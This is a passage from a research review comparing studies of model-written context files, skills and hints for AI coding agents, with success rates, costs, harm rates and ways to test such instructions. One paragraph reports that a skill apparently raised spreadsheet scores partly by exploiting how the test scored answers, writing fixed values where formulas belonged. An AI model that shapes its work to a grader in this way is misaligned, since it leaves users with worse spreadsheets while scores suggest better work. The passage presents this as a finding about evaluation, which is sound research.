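Reuse also changes what an experiment can measure. Running 100 tasks with and without one model-written file gives a good estimate of that file's harm and repair rates, but the file is only one sample of the model's writing, whereas separate hints for 100 questions would be 100 samples. Estimating how often a model writes harmful files requires testing many files.

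### Context files in code repositories

More than 60,000 public code repositories contain a context file, and many coding agents have a built-in command that writes one. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, which come from popular Python projects without context files. They also built CTXBENCH, a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had added a context file. Those files averaged 641 words.

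Four agents attempted each task once without a context file and once with a file written by the agent's own model, using the command that the agent's maker recommends. On CTXBENCH, the agents also attempted each task with the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if the agent's code passed all the tests.

| Agent's model | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, model's file | CTXBENCH, no file | CTXBENCH, model's file | CTXBENCH, developers' file |
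|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 48.8% | 48.3% | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Compared with having no file, model-written files on average slightly lowered success on both benchmarks, and developers' files slightly raised it, but none of these differences is statistically significant. The developers' files beat the model-written ones by 4.2 percentage points, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). The paper reports this gap as 7%, which is the relative difference.

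Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest loss on CTXBENCH, where it solved 101 tasks without a context file and 90 with one it wrote itself. It must have failed at least 11 tasks that it had solved without the file, a harm rate of at least 10.9%. Chance probably explains part of this loss, because it is the largest of eight changes, each based on one run per task.

The effect on the agents' work was much more consistent. The next table gives the average steps and cost per task. A step is one action, such as running a command or editing a file.

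| Agent's model | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, model's file | CTXBENCH, no file | CTXBENCH, model's file | CTXBENCH, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.4, $1.30 | 57.2, $1.51 | 40.7, $1.15 | 46.5, $1.33 | 45.3, $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.5, $0.32 | 12.7, $0.43 | 12.1, $0.38 | 13.1, $0.57 | 13.6, $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 40.9, $0.18 | 45.2, $0.22 | 40.6, $0.18 | 46.9, $0.20 | 46.6, $0.19 |
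| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 29.7, $0.12 | 32.2, $0.13 | 31.5, $0.13 | 34.2, $0.15 | 32.8, $0.15 |

Agents took more steps and cost more with a file than without one in all 12 comparisons. Model-written files raised costs by an average of 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH, and developers' files raised them by about 19%.

Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this to the agents' behavior. The agents largely followed the instructions in the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. With a context file, they also ran more tests and searched and read more code.

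Most context files included a project overview, but this did not help the agents find the right code. They took about as many steps as before to reach a file that the developers' own fix had changed. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps because it searched for the context file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its prompt.

Having a stronger model write the files did not reliably help. When the two weaker models used files written by GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of their own, their success rate rose by 2% on SWE-bench Lite and fell by 3% on CTXBENCH.

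Passing tests is also a narrow measure of a context file's value. A developer may want a file that makes agents follow the project's coding style, even if it doesn't help them fix more bugs. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting context files to such requirements and leaving out what the project's documentation already covers.

### A null result from 17 tasks

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) also found no benefit for correctness, using newer models and far fewer tasks. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks from three Python projects, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the same 15 and two more. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times with no context, three times with the whole context file in the prompt, and three times with a set of files on different topics that it could read when needed.

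| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 24 of 45 (53.3%) | 30 of 51 (58.8%) |
| Whole file in the prompt | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) |
| Topic files read on demand | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 27 of 51 (52.9%) |

Khatri estimated from these results that any difference between conditions is under 10 percentage points for Claude Code and under 15 for Codex. Even if those limits are right, the experiment would probably miss some effects that matter, such as a five-point loss from a file that made an agent fail one more task in 20.

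The limits are also uncertain. Khatri calculated them by repeatedly resampling the same 15 or 17 tasks. On most of these tasks, the agent always passed or always failed, whatever the context, so most of each sample shows no difference. Other tasks, where the agent might pass or fail, could give a different result.

In Khatri's own simulations, an experiment with 17 tasks and three attempts per condition, like the one Khatri ran, detected a real difference of 30 points only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point difference 80% of the time would take about 120 to 200 tasks. The average changes Gloaguen and colleagues measured on CTXBENCH, a loss of 1.8 points and a gain of 2.4, are far too small for Khatri's experiment to confirm or rule out.

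Four tasks were more informative because Codex sometimes passed them and sometimes failed. It passed seven of 12 attempts without context, and five of 12 in each of the other conditions. This gives no sign of a benefit, but a difference of two attempts is weak evidence of harm.

Khatri also read the attempts that failed only one to four tests, to see whether a fact from the context file could have helped them pass. The agents seemed to lack skill more than knowledge of the project. In one task, the code had to refresh an authentication token in advance, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. When Khatri reran this task, Claude Code passed two of three attempts without context, one with the context file, and none with the topic files.

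In one project, the context file seemed to save Claude Code time. The file included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Without context, Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times per attempt on average and took 2,689 seconds. With the file in its prompt, it ran the full set 2.44 times and took 2,066 seconds. This comparison covers only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern only after the experiment.

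The example may help explain why studies disagree about how context files affect an agent's workload. Khatri cites Lulla and colleagues (2026), who found that agents finished sooner and produced less output with these files. The average effect depends on what the files contain, because a warning about a slow command can save work, while an instruction to run more tests adds it.

### Which models write useful skills

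In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of six models that use skills with five models that write them. The tasks covered household chores in a text simulation, spreadsheets, software bugs, web searches and calls to software functions.

In each pairing, the user model first attempted half of the tasks. The writer model read the log of each attempt and listed up to three patterns that had led to success or failure. It then merged these lists into one skill of at most 3,000 characters. The user model attempted the other half of the tasks with this skill in its prompt. Huang and colleagues compared its scores with and without the skill, averaging three runs of each.

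Of the 150 results, 112 were gains (75%), 37 were losses (25%) and one showed no change. Losses were most common in household chores, at 47% of pairings, and least common in spreadsheets and software bugs, at 13%. Some losses are small enough to be due to chance, but 17 of the 37 are larger than two percentage points.

The table shows how much each writer's skills changed the six users' scores on average, in percentage points.

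| Writer | Household chores | Spreadsheets | Software bugs | Web searches | Function calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.66 | +1.67 | +2.45 | +3.77 | +3.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.62 | +3.22 | +2.51 | +4.85 | +4.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.62 | +4.11 | +1.62 | −0.12 | +1.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.42 | +5.86 | +3.11 | +2.95 | +3.38 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +0.50 | +3.33 | +0.91 | +0.08 | +1.84 |

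Neither a model's size nor its own performance on the tasks predicted how useful its skills would be. GPT-5.4 mini wrote more useful skills than the larger GPT-5.4 for all five kinds of task, although the difference on software bugs was tiny. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's skills were more useful than Gemini 3.1 Pro's for four of the five. On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 scored highest when the models worked without skills, but the skills it wrote were the least useful.

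A skill written by a weaker model sometimes lowered a stronger model's score. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.97% on web searches without a skill and 52.49% with one from Qwen3.5-35B, which scored only 40.55% by itself. That is a net loss of about 6% of Gemini's right answers, but chance could account for much of it. The reported scores fit three runs of 134 questions, so the drop of 3.48 points would be 14 answers out of 402. Gemini also lost 4.23 points with a skill from GPT-5.4, which was much better at web searches than Qwen.

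The largest gain in the grid also came from a skill file written by a weaker model. GPT-5.4 scored 37.17% on spreadsheet tasks without a skill file and 51.83% with one written by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 25.00% by itself. Flash-Lite did not need to be able to solve the tasks, because it was summarising GPT-5.4's successes and failures.

Part of this gain probably came from learning how the test scores answers. Flash-Lite's skill included an instruction never to rely on the spreadsheet program to evaluate formulas. Skills generally led GPT-5.4 to calculate results in Python and write the final values into the cells instead of formulas, which were less reliable under the test's scoring. But fixed values are worse for someone who wants a spreadsheet that updates when the data change.

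### Skills written without experience

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for model-written skills, but its models had no record of earlier attempts to learn from. Agents attempted 84 tasks from 11 fields, including healthcare, finance and manufacturing. They tried each task without a skill, with skills that people had selected and checked, and after being told to write down useful procedures themselves before starting.

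| Model | No skill | Human-curated skills | Self-generated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.3% | 48.7% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.0% | 45.3% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.6% | 44.7% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.6% | 44.5% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.6% | 41.2% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3% | 31.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 27.7% | 11.0% |

Human-curated skills raised success by 16.2 percentage points on average, while self-generated skills lowered it by an average of 1.3 points across the five models tested with them. Most of that loss came from GPT-5.2, whose success fell by 5.6 points. The other four models lost 0.3 points on average. The averages in the paper's results table suggest a larger loss of 3.3 points because they compare seven models without skills to five with self-generated ones.

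Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that models cannot reliably write the procedures that would help them. In the agents' logs, the researchers found that some self-generated skills were too vague, such as advice to use a common data-processing library without explaining how to use it. In specialised fields, the models often did not recognise that they needed a special procedure.

Each model in this experiment wrote its procedures and then solved the task in the same session, so no other task depended on the text and the experiment did not test reuse. The writers in Huang and colleagues' grid could also learn from many logged attempts, which may be why their skills usually helped. But the two studies also used different tasks and models, so comparing them cannot show how much the logs contributed.

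Even the curated skills lowered success on 16 of the 84 tasks. Success fell most, by 39.3 points, on a task about merging taxonomies. It fell by 14.3 points on a task about power flow in an electricity network and by 11.4 on one about detecting exoplanets. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that the skills gave conflicting guidance or added complexity to tasks the models could already handle, but they did not test either explanation. The paper does not report how many tasks got worse with self-generated skills.

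These figures come from the February 2026 version of *SkillsBench*. In a later version, which has 87 tasks, one session writes the skills and a fresh session uses them to solve the task. Scores from different papers can therefore be hard to compare. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) used the 87 tasks and found that only 79 of them were also in the 86-task version used by an earlier paper, and that some of those 79 had changed.

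### Why stored instructions can do harm

One proposed cause is that the files repeat what the agent can already find in the project. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by deleting the documentation and example code after the models had written their context files. They tested three of the four agents, omitting Claude Code because of its cost. With the documentation and examples gone, model-written files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. This is good evidence that the files usually fail to help because they are redundant, and suggests that they may be useful in projects with little documentation.

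It is weaker evidence that redundant text does harm. Showing that would require comparing a context file with irrelevant text of the same length, which neither this study nor *SkillsBench* did. The results on length alone are mixed. Gloaguen and colleagues found no relationship between a context file's length and success. In *SkillsBench*, the most exhaustive skills lowered success by 2.9 points while shorter ones raised it, but the exhaustive skills were for different tasks. Without skills, the models already succeeded on about 43% of those tasks, compared with about 20–27% of the others, so their success rate had more room to fall.

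The best-supported explanation for the higher costs is that the agents did extra work. Gloaguen and colleagues removed one kind of content at a time from the model-written files and ran GPT-5.2 again. Removing the testing instructions lowered the cost per task from $0.47 to $0.37 on CTXBENCH and from $0.33 to $0.28 on SWE-bench Lite, and both changes were statistically significant. Removing the tool instructions lowered the cost only on SWE-bench Lite.

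None of these removals changed the success rate significantly. Removing the testing instructions raised it by 3.4 points on one benchmark and lowered it by 1.5 on the other. The instructions clearly made the agent do more work, but the idea that this extra work also made it fail more tasks is conjecture.

A third possibility is overfitting, where a skill fits the tasks it came from too closely. A writer that reads logs from a few dozen tasks could mistake a quirk of those tasks for a general rule. Comparing a skill's effect on the tasks in the logs with its effect on new ones would test this directly. Huang and colleagues tested only on new tasks, which gives a fairer measure of a skill's value but does not show how much of a failure is due to overfitting. The new tasks also came from the same benchmarks as the ones in the logs, so a skill could still gain from habits that suit only one benchmark.

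The closest evidence comes from a second spreadsheet test, in which Huang and colleagues had the agents work inside Claude Code and Codex instead of the original test program. Across 12 pairings, skills raised scores by only 0.4 points on average. GPT-5.4 lost 5.5 points with a skill from GPT-5.4 mini, although the same pairing had gained 9.0 points in the original program. This fits the idea that the skills had overfitted to the original program. The higher starting score in Codex could also explain the loss, because GPT-5.4 started from 53.5% there, compared with 37.17% before, and so had fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose. Overfitting cannot explain the context-file results in the same way, since the models wrote those files from the code and not from earlier tasks.

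Finally, a file may contain habits that suit one model and not another, like the mismatches between teachers and students in the previous section. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving the same skill to all six models. GPT-5.4 mini wrote one spreadsheet skill from GPT-5.4's logs and another from Qwen3.5-9B's, the weakest of the six on spreadsheets. The skill from GPT-5.4's logs raised every model's score, by amounts ranging from 1.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 9.5 for Qwen3.5-35B. The skill from Qwen3.5-9B's logs lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points.

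The same text can clearly have different effects on different models, but the reasons are less certain because they come from reading the agents' logs. Some skills led Qwen3.5-9B to edit spreadsheets in place instead of reading in a whole table and writing it back. This preserved more of the spreadsheet's structure but required more complicated code, which the model made more mistakes writing.

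## Testing generated instructions before they are used

Developers can test hints and stored instructions before a receiver relies on them. The table lists the main checks in the order a developer could apply them.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses | Cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | Leaked answers, false certainty, needless steps | True, sensible advice that misleads | One model call, or a person's time | Tested, and poor at predicting usefulness |
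| Trying it once on the receiver | Hints that fail to repair an answer, or that break one | Effects hidden by chance | One receiver call per try, plus known answers | In use for training data, but not tested separately |
| Comparing many results with and without it | Net losses and high harm rates | Small effects, and harm to other receivers | Often hundreds of runs | Tested for stored skills |
| Giving no hint when the receiver will probably succeed | Harm to answers that needed no help | Harm to right answers flagged by mistake | A trained predictor | Only proposed for hints; a similar gate often did harm |
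| Showing the writer a first attempt | Advice that ignores the receiver's own work | Mistaken criticism | A second receiver call | Tested, with mixed results |
| Running a skill again after each edit | Edits that make the skill worse | Skills that suit only the test task | Several agent runs per edit | Tested, mostly on the same tasks |

### Reading the text

The easiest check is to have a model or a person read the hint and reject it if it breaks a rule. When Hou and colleagues built their training data, they had GPT-5 check the hints against four main rules. A hint must not give away the answer, express certainty or add unnecessary reasoning steps, and it must prompt the receiver to distinguish between two plausible answers. GPT-5 flagged 8.4% of first drafts for changes. Hou and colleagues dropped the 2.6% of hints that still broke a rule after revision.

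In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), the model that writes the hints knows the right answer, so its hints must not mention option letters or state the correct value, and they must be no longer than three sentences. Some rules apply to only one kind of question. For example, when the question is whether a statement about sport is plausible, the hint also must not contain words such as "plausible" or "implausible".

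A true and sensible hint can satisfy all of these rules and still mislead, as the true statements about Iran did. Hou and colleagues' hint about the fire department vehicle was to check whether the people wore uniforms or summer clothes. For a photograph of off-duty firefighters in summer clothes, the same hint would be just as reasonable, but it could change the receiver's answer from "firefighters", which is right, to "visitors". An editor can judge a hint's claims and tone, but the harm depends on what the receiver would have answered without it.

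Huang and colleagues tested how well a model can identify useful skill files by reading them. GPT-5.4 read 151 pairs of skills, each pair written for the same receiver and kind of task, and predicted which skill would work better. It was right 46.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. When the two skills' effects differed by at least five percentage points, it was right only 15.8% of the time. That figure may come from few pairs, since it fits three of 19 or six of 38, but in those pairs the skill GPT-5.4 picked usually worked worse.

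In one pair with a large difference, the better skill described a specific failure and how to avoid it, while the worse one gave general procedural advice. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look for such differences across many pairs and kept three criteria that matched the measured results: a good skill explains how failures happen, gives specific actions, and lists risky actions to avoid. With these criteria, the judge chose correctly 73.8% of the time. The criteria came from pairs in the same set of results, so this figure probably overstates how well they would work on new skills.

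Better evidence comes from adding the criteria to the instructions for writing new skills. This raised scores by 1.55 points on average, with gains in all nine combinations tested. Adding generic criteria, such as clarity and completeness, lowered scores by 0.59 points on average. Reading a skill is therefore more useful when the reader looks for features that earlier tests have linked to success.

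Some systems still check generated instructions only by having a model read them. In *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026), a model compares the old and new versions of a skill and gives the new version two scores from 0 to 1, one for keeping the useful rules and one for being general enough. The system accepts the edit if both scores are at least 0.5. This can catch an edit that deletes a valid rule, but no agent tries the new version before the system accepts it.

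### Trying the hint on the receiver

Hou and colleagues also tried each training hint on the receiver itself, in a loop with three roles:

1. The proposer, GPT-5, gets the photograph, the question, the right answer with an explanation, and the receiver's original answer and reasoning. It writes a hint.
2. The editor, also GPT-5, applies the rules described above and rewrites the hint if necessary.
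3. The receiver acts as the verifier by answering the question again with the hint.

If the new answer is right, the loop ends and the hint can go into the training data. If it is wrong, the proposer receives the failed answer and writes another hint, for at most three rounds.

For a question the receiver originally got wrong, the loop searches for a hint that corrects the answer. If no hint does, Hou and colleagues leave the question out of this stage of training. For a question the receiver already got right, the loop searches for a hint that keeps the answer right. If the hint from every round makes the answer wrong, they discard the hints.

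The proposer and the final check both need the right answer, so the loop can filter training data but cannot screen a live hint for a question whose answer is unknown. The loop accounted for about $150 of the $260 that Hou and colleagues spent building their data.

One right answer is also weak evidence that a hint is good. If a receiver gets a question right 20% of the time, it has a 51% chance of failing all three unhinted runs, which would put the question in the group that needs repair. If the receiver then tries three hints that have no effect, it still has a 49% chance of getting at least one right answer, in which case the loop would record a successful repair.

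The check is also lenient on questions the receiver already gets right. If each new hint had a 50% chance of making the receiver answer incorrectly, at least one of three would still pass 87.5% of the time. Testing each hint on the receiver several times would make the check stricter but take proportionally more compute.

Hou and colleagues did not compare their writer with one trained on hints that had not gone through the loop, so the loop's contribution is unknown. A writer trained only on hints that had passed the loop still had harm rates of 4.1% to 8.0% on new questions. The next section covers a separate method, which trains a writer on the measured outcomes of its own hints.

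### Looking for leaked answers

Because the proposer knew the right answers, Hou and colleagues checked whether the trained writer's hints gave them away. They read 100 of its hints for test questions, along with the questions and answer options, and found no leaks. If 3% of all the hints leaked an answer, a sample of 100 would contain no leaks about 5% of the time, so this check cannot rule out a leakage rate of almost 3%.

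Another test used small text classifiers trained to choose the right option without seeing the photograph or the question. Some classifiers saw only the four options, and others also saw the hint. If the hints leaked answers, the classifiers with hints should have done better. Accuracy was 24.6% to 27.4% with the options alone and 22.4% to 30.5% with hints, while guessing would give 25%. Hints did not raise accuracy significantly for any of the three receivers or the three classifier designs.

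These results make obvious leakage unlikely, but the classifiers may have been too weak to find subtler clues. In all three examples that Hou and colleagues print in full, the hint contrasts the right answer with the receiver's wrong one, so guessing between the two would be right half the time. These examples are successful repairs, so they may not be typical. For two receivers, the confidence intervals for the most flexible classifier also reach about 38%. A stronger check would give a large language model the options and the hint without the photograph.

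### Comparing results with and without the hint

The most direct test is to run the receiver on many tasks with and without the instruction, and count the repairs and harms. The tasks must be held out, meaning nobody used them to write or choose the instruction. This test needs known answers too, but a developer can use it to approve a hint writer or a skill file before applying either to questions whose answers are unknown.

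A low number of harms proves little unless the receiver had many right answers to lose. Suppose that a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, each right answer would have a 99% chance of surviving, and the chance of seeing no harm in n right answers would be

0.99^n

If an instruction makes 1% of previously correct answers wrong, the chance of seeing no harm in n such answers is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. To claim with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 1%, the developer therefore needs about 300 previously correct answers, none of which go wrong. For a receiver with a base accuracy of 80%, that takes about 375 questions. If one answer goes wrong, the developer needs about 470 previously correct answers to support the same claim, and if two go wrong, about 630.

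A quick version of this calculation puts the harm rate below about 3/n when none of n right answers becomes wrong. In one of Hou and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-5.2 revised its answers after criticism from GPT-5.2-Pro, and none of its 1,033 right answers became wrong. The paper gives a confidence interval of 0% to 0% because its method resamples the observed results, which included no harms. The quick calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.3%.

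The requirement is harder to meet if the receiver's answers vary by chance. If 1% of its right answers become wrong when it repeats the questions, it would lose about three out of 300 even with an empty hint, so the developer would need to rerun the questions without hints and collect more data.

Testing for a net loss is a different problem. Suppose that hints spoil 40 answers and repair 30 in a test of 1,000 questions, so accuracy falls by one percentage point. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, ignores the 930 questions whose result did not change. If hints made no difference to accuracy, each of the other 70 would be equally likely to be a harm or a repair. The test statistic is

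(40 − 30)² / (40 + 30) = 1.43

which gives p = 0.23. A gap at least this large would occur about 23% of the time by chance alone, so the result does not show that the hints lower accuracy.

The result also doesn't show that the instructions are safe. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of about 2.6 points to a gain of about 0.6. For p to fall below 0.05, at least 44 of the 70 changed answers would have to be harms, leaving at most 26 repairs. If the proportions stayed the same, the test would need about 2,700 questions to reach that threshold. A developer who needs to avoid a one-point loss therefore has to plan for thousands of questions, or decide in advance to reject any instruction that shows no clear benefit.

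The result also applies only to the receiver tested. Huang and colleagues found that the same spreadsheet skill can help one model and hurt another. In *OpenSkill* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote skills by three methods, and four weaker models used them unchanged. Skills from two of the methods transferred well, but the models did worse with skills from the third, AutoSkill, than with no skills. A developer should repeat the comparison whenever the receiver changes, including when a provider replaces the model behind a service.

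### Deciding when to give no hint

Hou and colleagues' error classifier, described in the first section, could limit hints to questions the receiver is likely to get wrong without one. This would help keep misleading hints from spoiling answers the receiver would probably get right on its own.

The classifier gives each question a risk score, and the developer chooses a threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the receiver's errors but also flags more questions the receiver would get right. The ROC curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of right answers flagged at every threshold. The area under the curve is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. Hou and colleagues' classifiers scored 0.79 to 0.81.

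In the reported results for Claude 4.5 Haiku, the classifier caught 76% of the errors, but only 41% of the questions it flagged were errors. It was not tested as a gate, but its probable effect can be estimated from Haiku's results on the 1,145 test questions. If the same percentages held there, the gate would flag about 189 of the 249 questions that Haiku gets wrong and 272 of the 896 that it gets right. If hints repaired and harmed flagged answers at their usual rates, they would repair about 93 answers and harm 16, for a net gain of 77, compared with 69 when every question gets a hint.

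The same gate could matter more for a stronger receiver. If it caught the same shares of errors and right answers for Claude 4.5 Opus, about 30 of the 39 repairs and 10 of the 32 harms would remain, and the net gain would rise from seven answers to about 20.

These estimates are probably optimistic. The right answers that the classifier flags by mistake may be the ones the receiver was least sure of, which would make them easier to change to wrong answers. If all of Haiku's 54 harms were on flagged questions, the gate would leave 93 repairs and 54 harms, and its net gain would fall to 39.

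Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a gate of this kind in *The Intervention Paradox* and found that accurate predictions of failure did not prevent large losses in performance. A small critic model monitored an agent's work and stepped in when it put the probability of failure above 60%. One version undid the agent's last action and let it try again, and the other added a warning that the agent would probably fail. The critic could step in up to three times per task. Its area under the ROC curve for predicting failure was 0.94 on new tasks.

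The tests covered HotPotQA (questions that need facts from several documents), GAIA (general assistant tasks), and ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation). For each agent, the table gives the success rate without the critic and the best result from four versions of the system.

| Agent's model | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
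| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

No version improved any agent's results on HotPotQA or GAIA. Even with the best version, MiniMax-M2.1 lost at least 40% of its successes on HotPotQA. Vasudev and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the agents' difficulty using a correction halfway through a task. A critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than the original, which had 0.6 billion. The researchers also estimate that even perfect prediction would have added only four to eight points.

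Frequent checking may also have contributed. If a critic wrongly flags 10% of the steps in successful runs, and its mistakes are independent, a run of eight steps has a 57% chance of at least one needless interruption. The interventions also gave no advice about what to do differently, so the experiment is a poor guide to how a gate would work with useful hints. It does show that a developer cannot judge a gate by its predictions alone.

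Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 tasks before using such a system. The system should help if the agent's failure rate without it is higher than

harm rate / (repair rate + harm rate)

which is the break-even condition from the first section in another form. In the ALFWorld pilot with Qwen-3-8B, the repair rate was about 12% and the harm rate about 56%, so the agent had to fail more than 82% of the time for the system to help. It failed 89% of the time, and the full test of 202 tasks confirmed a gain of 2.8 points (p = 0.014).

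The estimated harm rate was very uncertain because an agent that fails 89% of the time has only five or six successes to lose in each run of 50 tasks. A pilot of this size is better at detecting severe harm. For example, MiniMax-M2.1 on HotPotQA would have had about 13 fewer successes out of 32.

### Showing the writer a first attempt

A writer model that is given the receiver's first attempt can base its advice on the receiver's actual reasoning instead of predicting its mistakes. Asawa and colleagues used this design for their tax problems and expected it to guard against harmful advice, because the writer would only have to check the attempt.

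The untrained writer's 12.8-point loss occurred even with this design. A first attempt shows the writer how the receiver reached its answer, but not whether the answer is right. A writer that cannot calculate the tax correctly may object to a correct step, giving the receiver a reason to change it.

Hou and colleagues' results for larger receivers suggest that comments on a finished answer can sometimes be safer than hints given beforehand. They compared their small writer's hints with criticism of the receiver's first answer by a more capable model from the same family.

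| Receiver | Harm rate, hint before | Harm rate, criticism after | Repair rate, hint before | Repair rate, criticism after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 3.07% | 0.95% | 37.9% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.28% | 1.05% | 28.0% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.32% | 0.00% | 30.4% | 2.7% |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 4.81% | 1.23% | 43.5% | 14.3% |
| Nova Pro | 6.99% | 6.36% | 43.6% | 30.1% |

For all five receivers, criticism turned fewer right answers wrong than the hints did, but it also corrected far fewer wrong ones, and final accuracy was slightly higher with the hints. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, a weaker receiver not among those five, criticism turned more right answers wrong than the hints did (9.04% against 6.03%). The criticism and the hints had different writers as well as different timing, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from seeing the first attempt.

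The extra calls do give the system two answers to choose from. If it can check them, for example by running software tests, it can keep the first answer when the revision fails the check.

### Running a skill, repairing it and running it again

Stored instructions justify more extensive testing because they can be reused across many tasks. Researchers have paid relatively little attention to this step. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found that more of the research dealt with accumulating and retrieving that information than with controlling or correcting it.

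*SKILLREVISE* (2026) describes a method for repairing a skill that a model has just written. An agent attempts a task with the skill, and a model examines the result to identify which checks failed, whether the skill contributed to the failures, and which working parts an edit must preserve. The model then edits the skill using a short list of general repair principles, and the agent tries the task again. After at most three revisions, the system keeps the version with the best measured result.

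The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 206 from three benchmarks. GPT-5.5 wrote and revised the skills for all five agents.

| Agent's model | No skill | Initial skill | Best of up to three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79 | 87 | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55 | 47 | 100 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47 | 53 | 86 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 33 | 42 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 65 | 95 |

Testing exposed initial skills that would have made the agents considerably worse. These skills lowered Claude Opus 4.7's total from 55 to 47, a harm rate of at least 15%. The drop was larger in a separate test of multi-turn function calling, where Qwen3-8B solved 42 of 100 tasks without a skill, 23 with the initial skills, and 59 with the revised ones.

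The gains from revision are harder to interpret because the system uses the same task to choose the best version of a skill and to score it. An agent with a 30% chance of solving a task has a 76% chance of solving it at least once in four attempts, even if the skill never improves. The agents without skills had only one attempt. A fair comparison would give them four and count a task as solved if any attempt passed.

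One control experiment bears on this problem but does not settle it. The researchers had the model rewrite skills freely after each failure, without the diagnosis or the rest of the method, and GPT-5.5 solved 33 of the 86 tasks from SkillsBench. It solved 53 with the full method and 35 with the initial skills. However, 33 is the result after the third rewrite. If the control had kept every earlier success, it could not have ended below 35, so it did not get the same benefit from repeated attempts.

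Other results suggest that some of the improvement is real. GPT-5.5's revised skills also helped four other models on the 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved, although each model did better with skills revised on its own attempts. This shows that the skills contain something other agents can use, but they were tested on the same tasks that had shaped them.

The method also cannot go back to using no skill. On a set of 70 difficult software tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 32 without a skill, 23 with the initial skills and 31 after up to three revisions. Adding "no skill" to the versions the system compares would be a simple safeguard.

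Other methods test a skill on tasks that were not used to create it. *SkillOpt* (2026) keeps an edited skill only if it improves the same receiver's score on a separate set of tasks. *Hierarchical Skill Evolution for Coding Agent* (2026) applies a similar test to a whole library of skills and keeps the previous version if the new one fails. *Hypothesis-Driven Skill Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) compares paired runs before approving a skill and keeps a record of rejected proposals.

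*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a gate can keep new skills from lowering an agent's success rate. The agent worked on Terminal-Bench 2 for five rounds and wrote new skills after each one. When the system accepted every skill, success rose until the third round and then fell, ending only two points above the first round. With a gate, success rose in every round and reached 72%, ten points above the best round without a gate, and the agent used about a fifth as many skills.

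Screening has two stages. First, each skill must have the required format, must not lower success on 14 held-out tasks, and must pass a model's review for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. The system then adds the skills that pass to a set one at a time, keeping each only if it improves the set's performance on the held-out tasks. This second stage can catch skills that are harmless alone but conflict with each other. Removing any of the three checks on individual skills lowered performance, and removing the held-out task test lowered it most.

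Fourteen tasks are very few for detecting harm. If the agent normally solves eight of them, a skill that gives each success a 10% chance of failing and fixes no failures has a 43% chance of showing no loss. The gate will also reject some good skills because of chance failures. Both stages use the same 14 tasks, so the chosen set may partly reflect luck. Shang and colleagues kept another 25 tasks for the final evaluation. This protects the reported result from that luck but does not make the gate more accurate.

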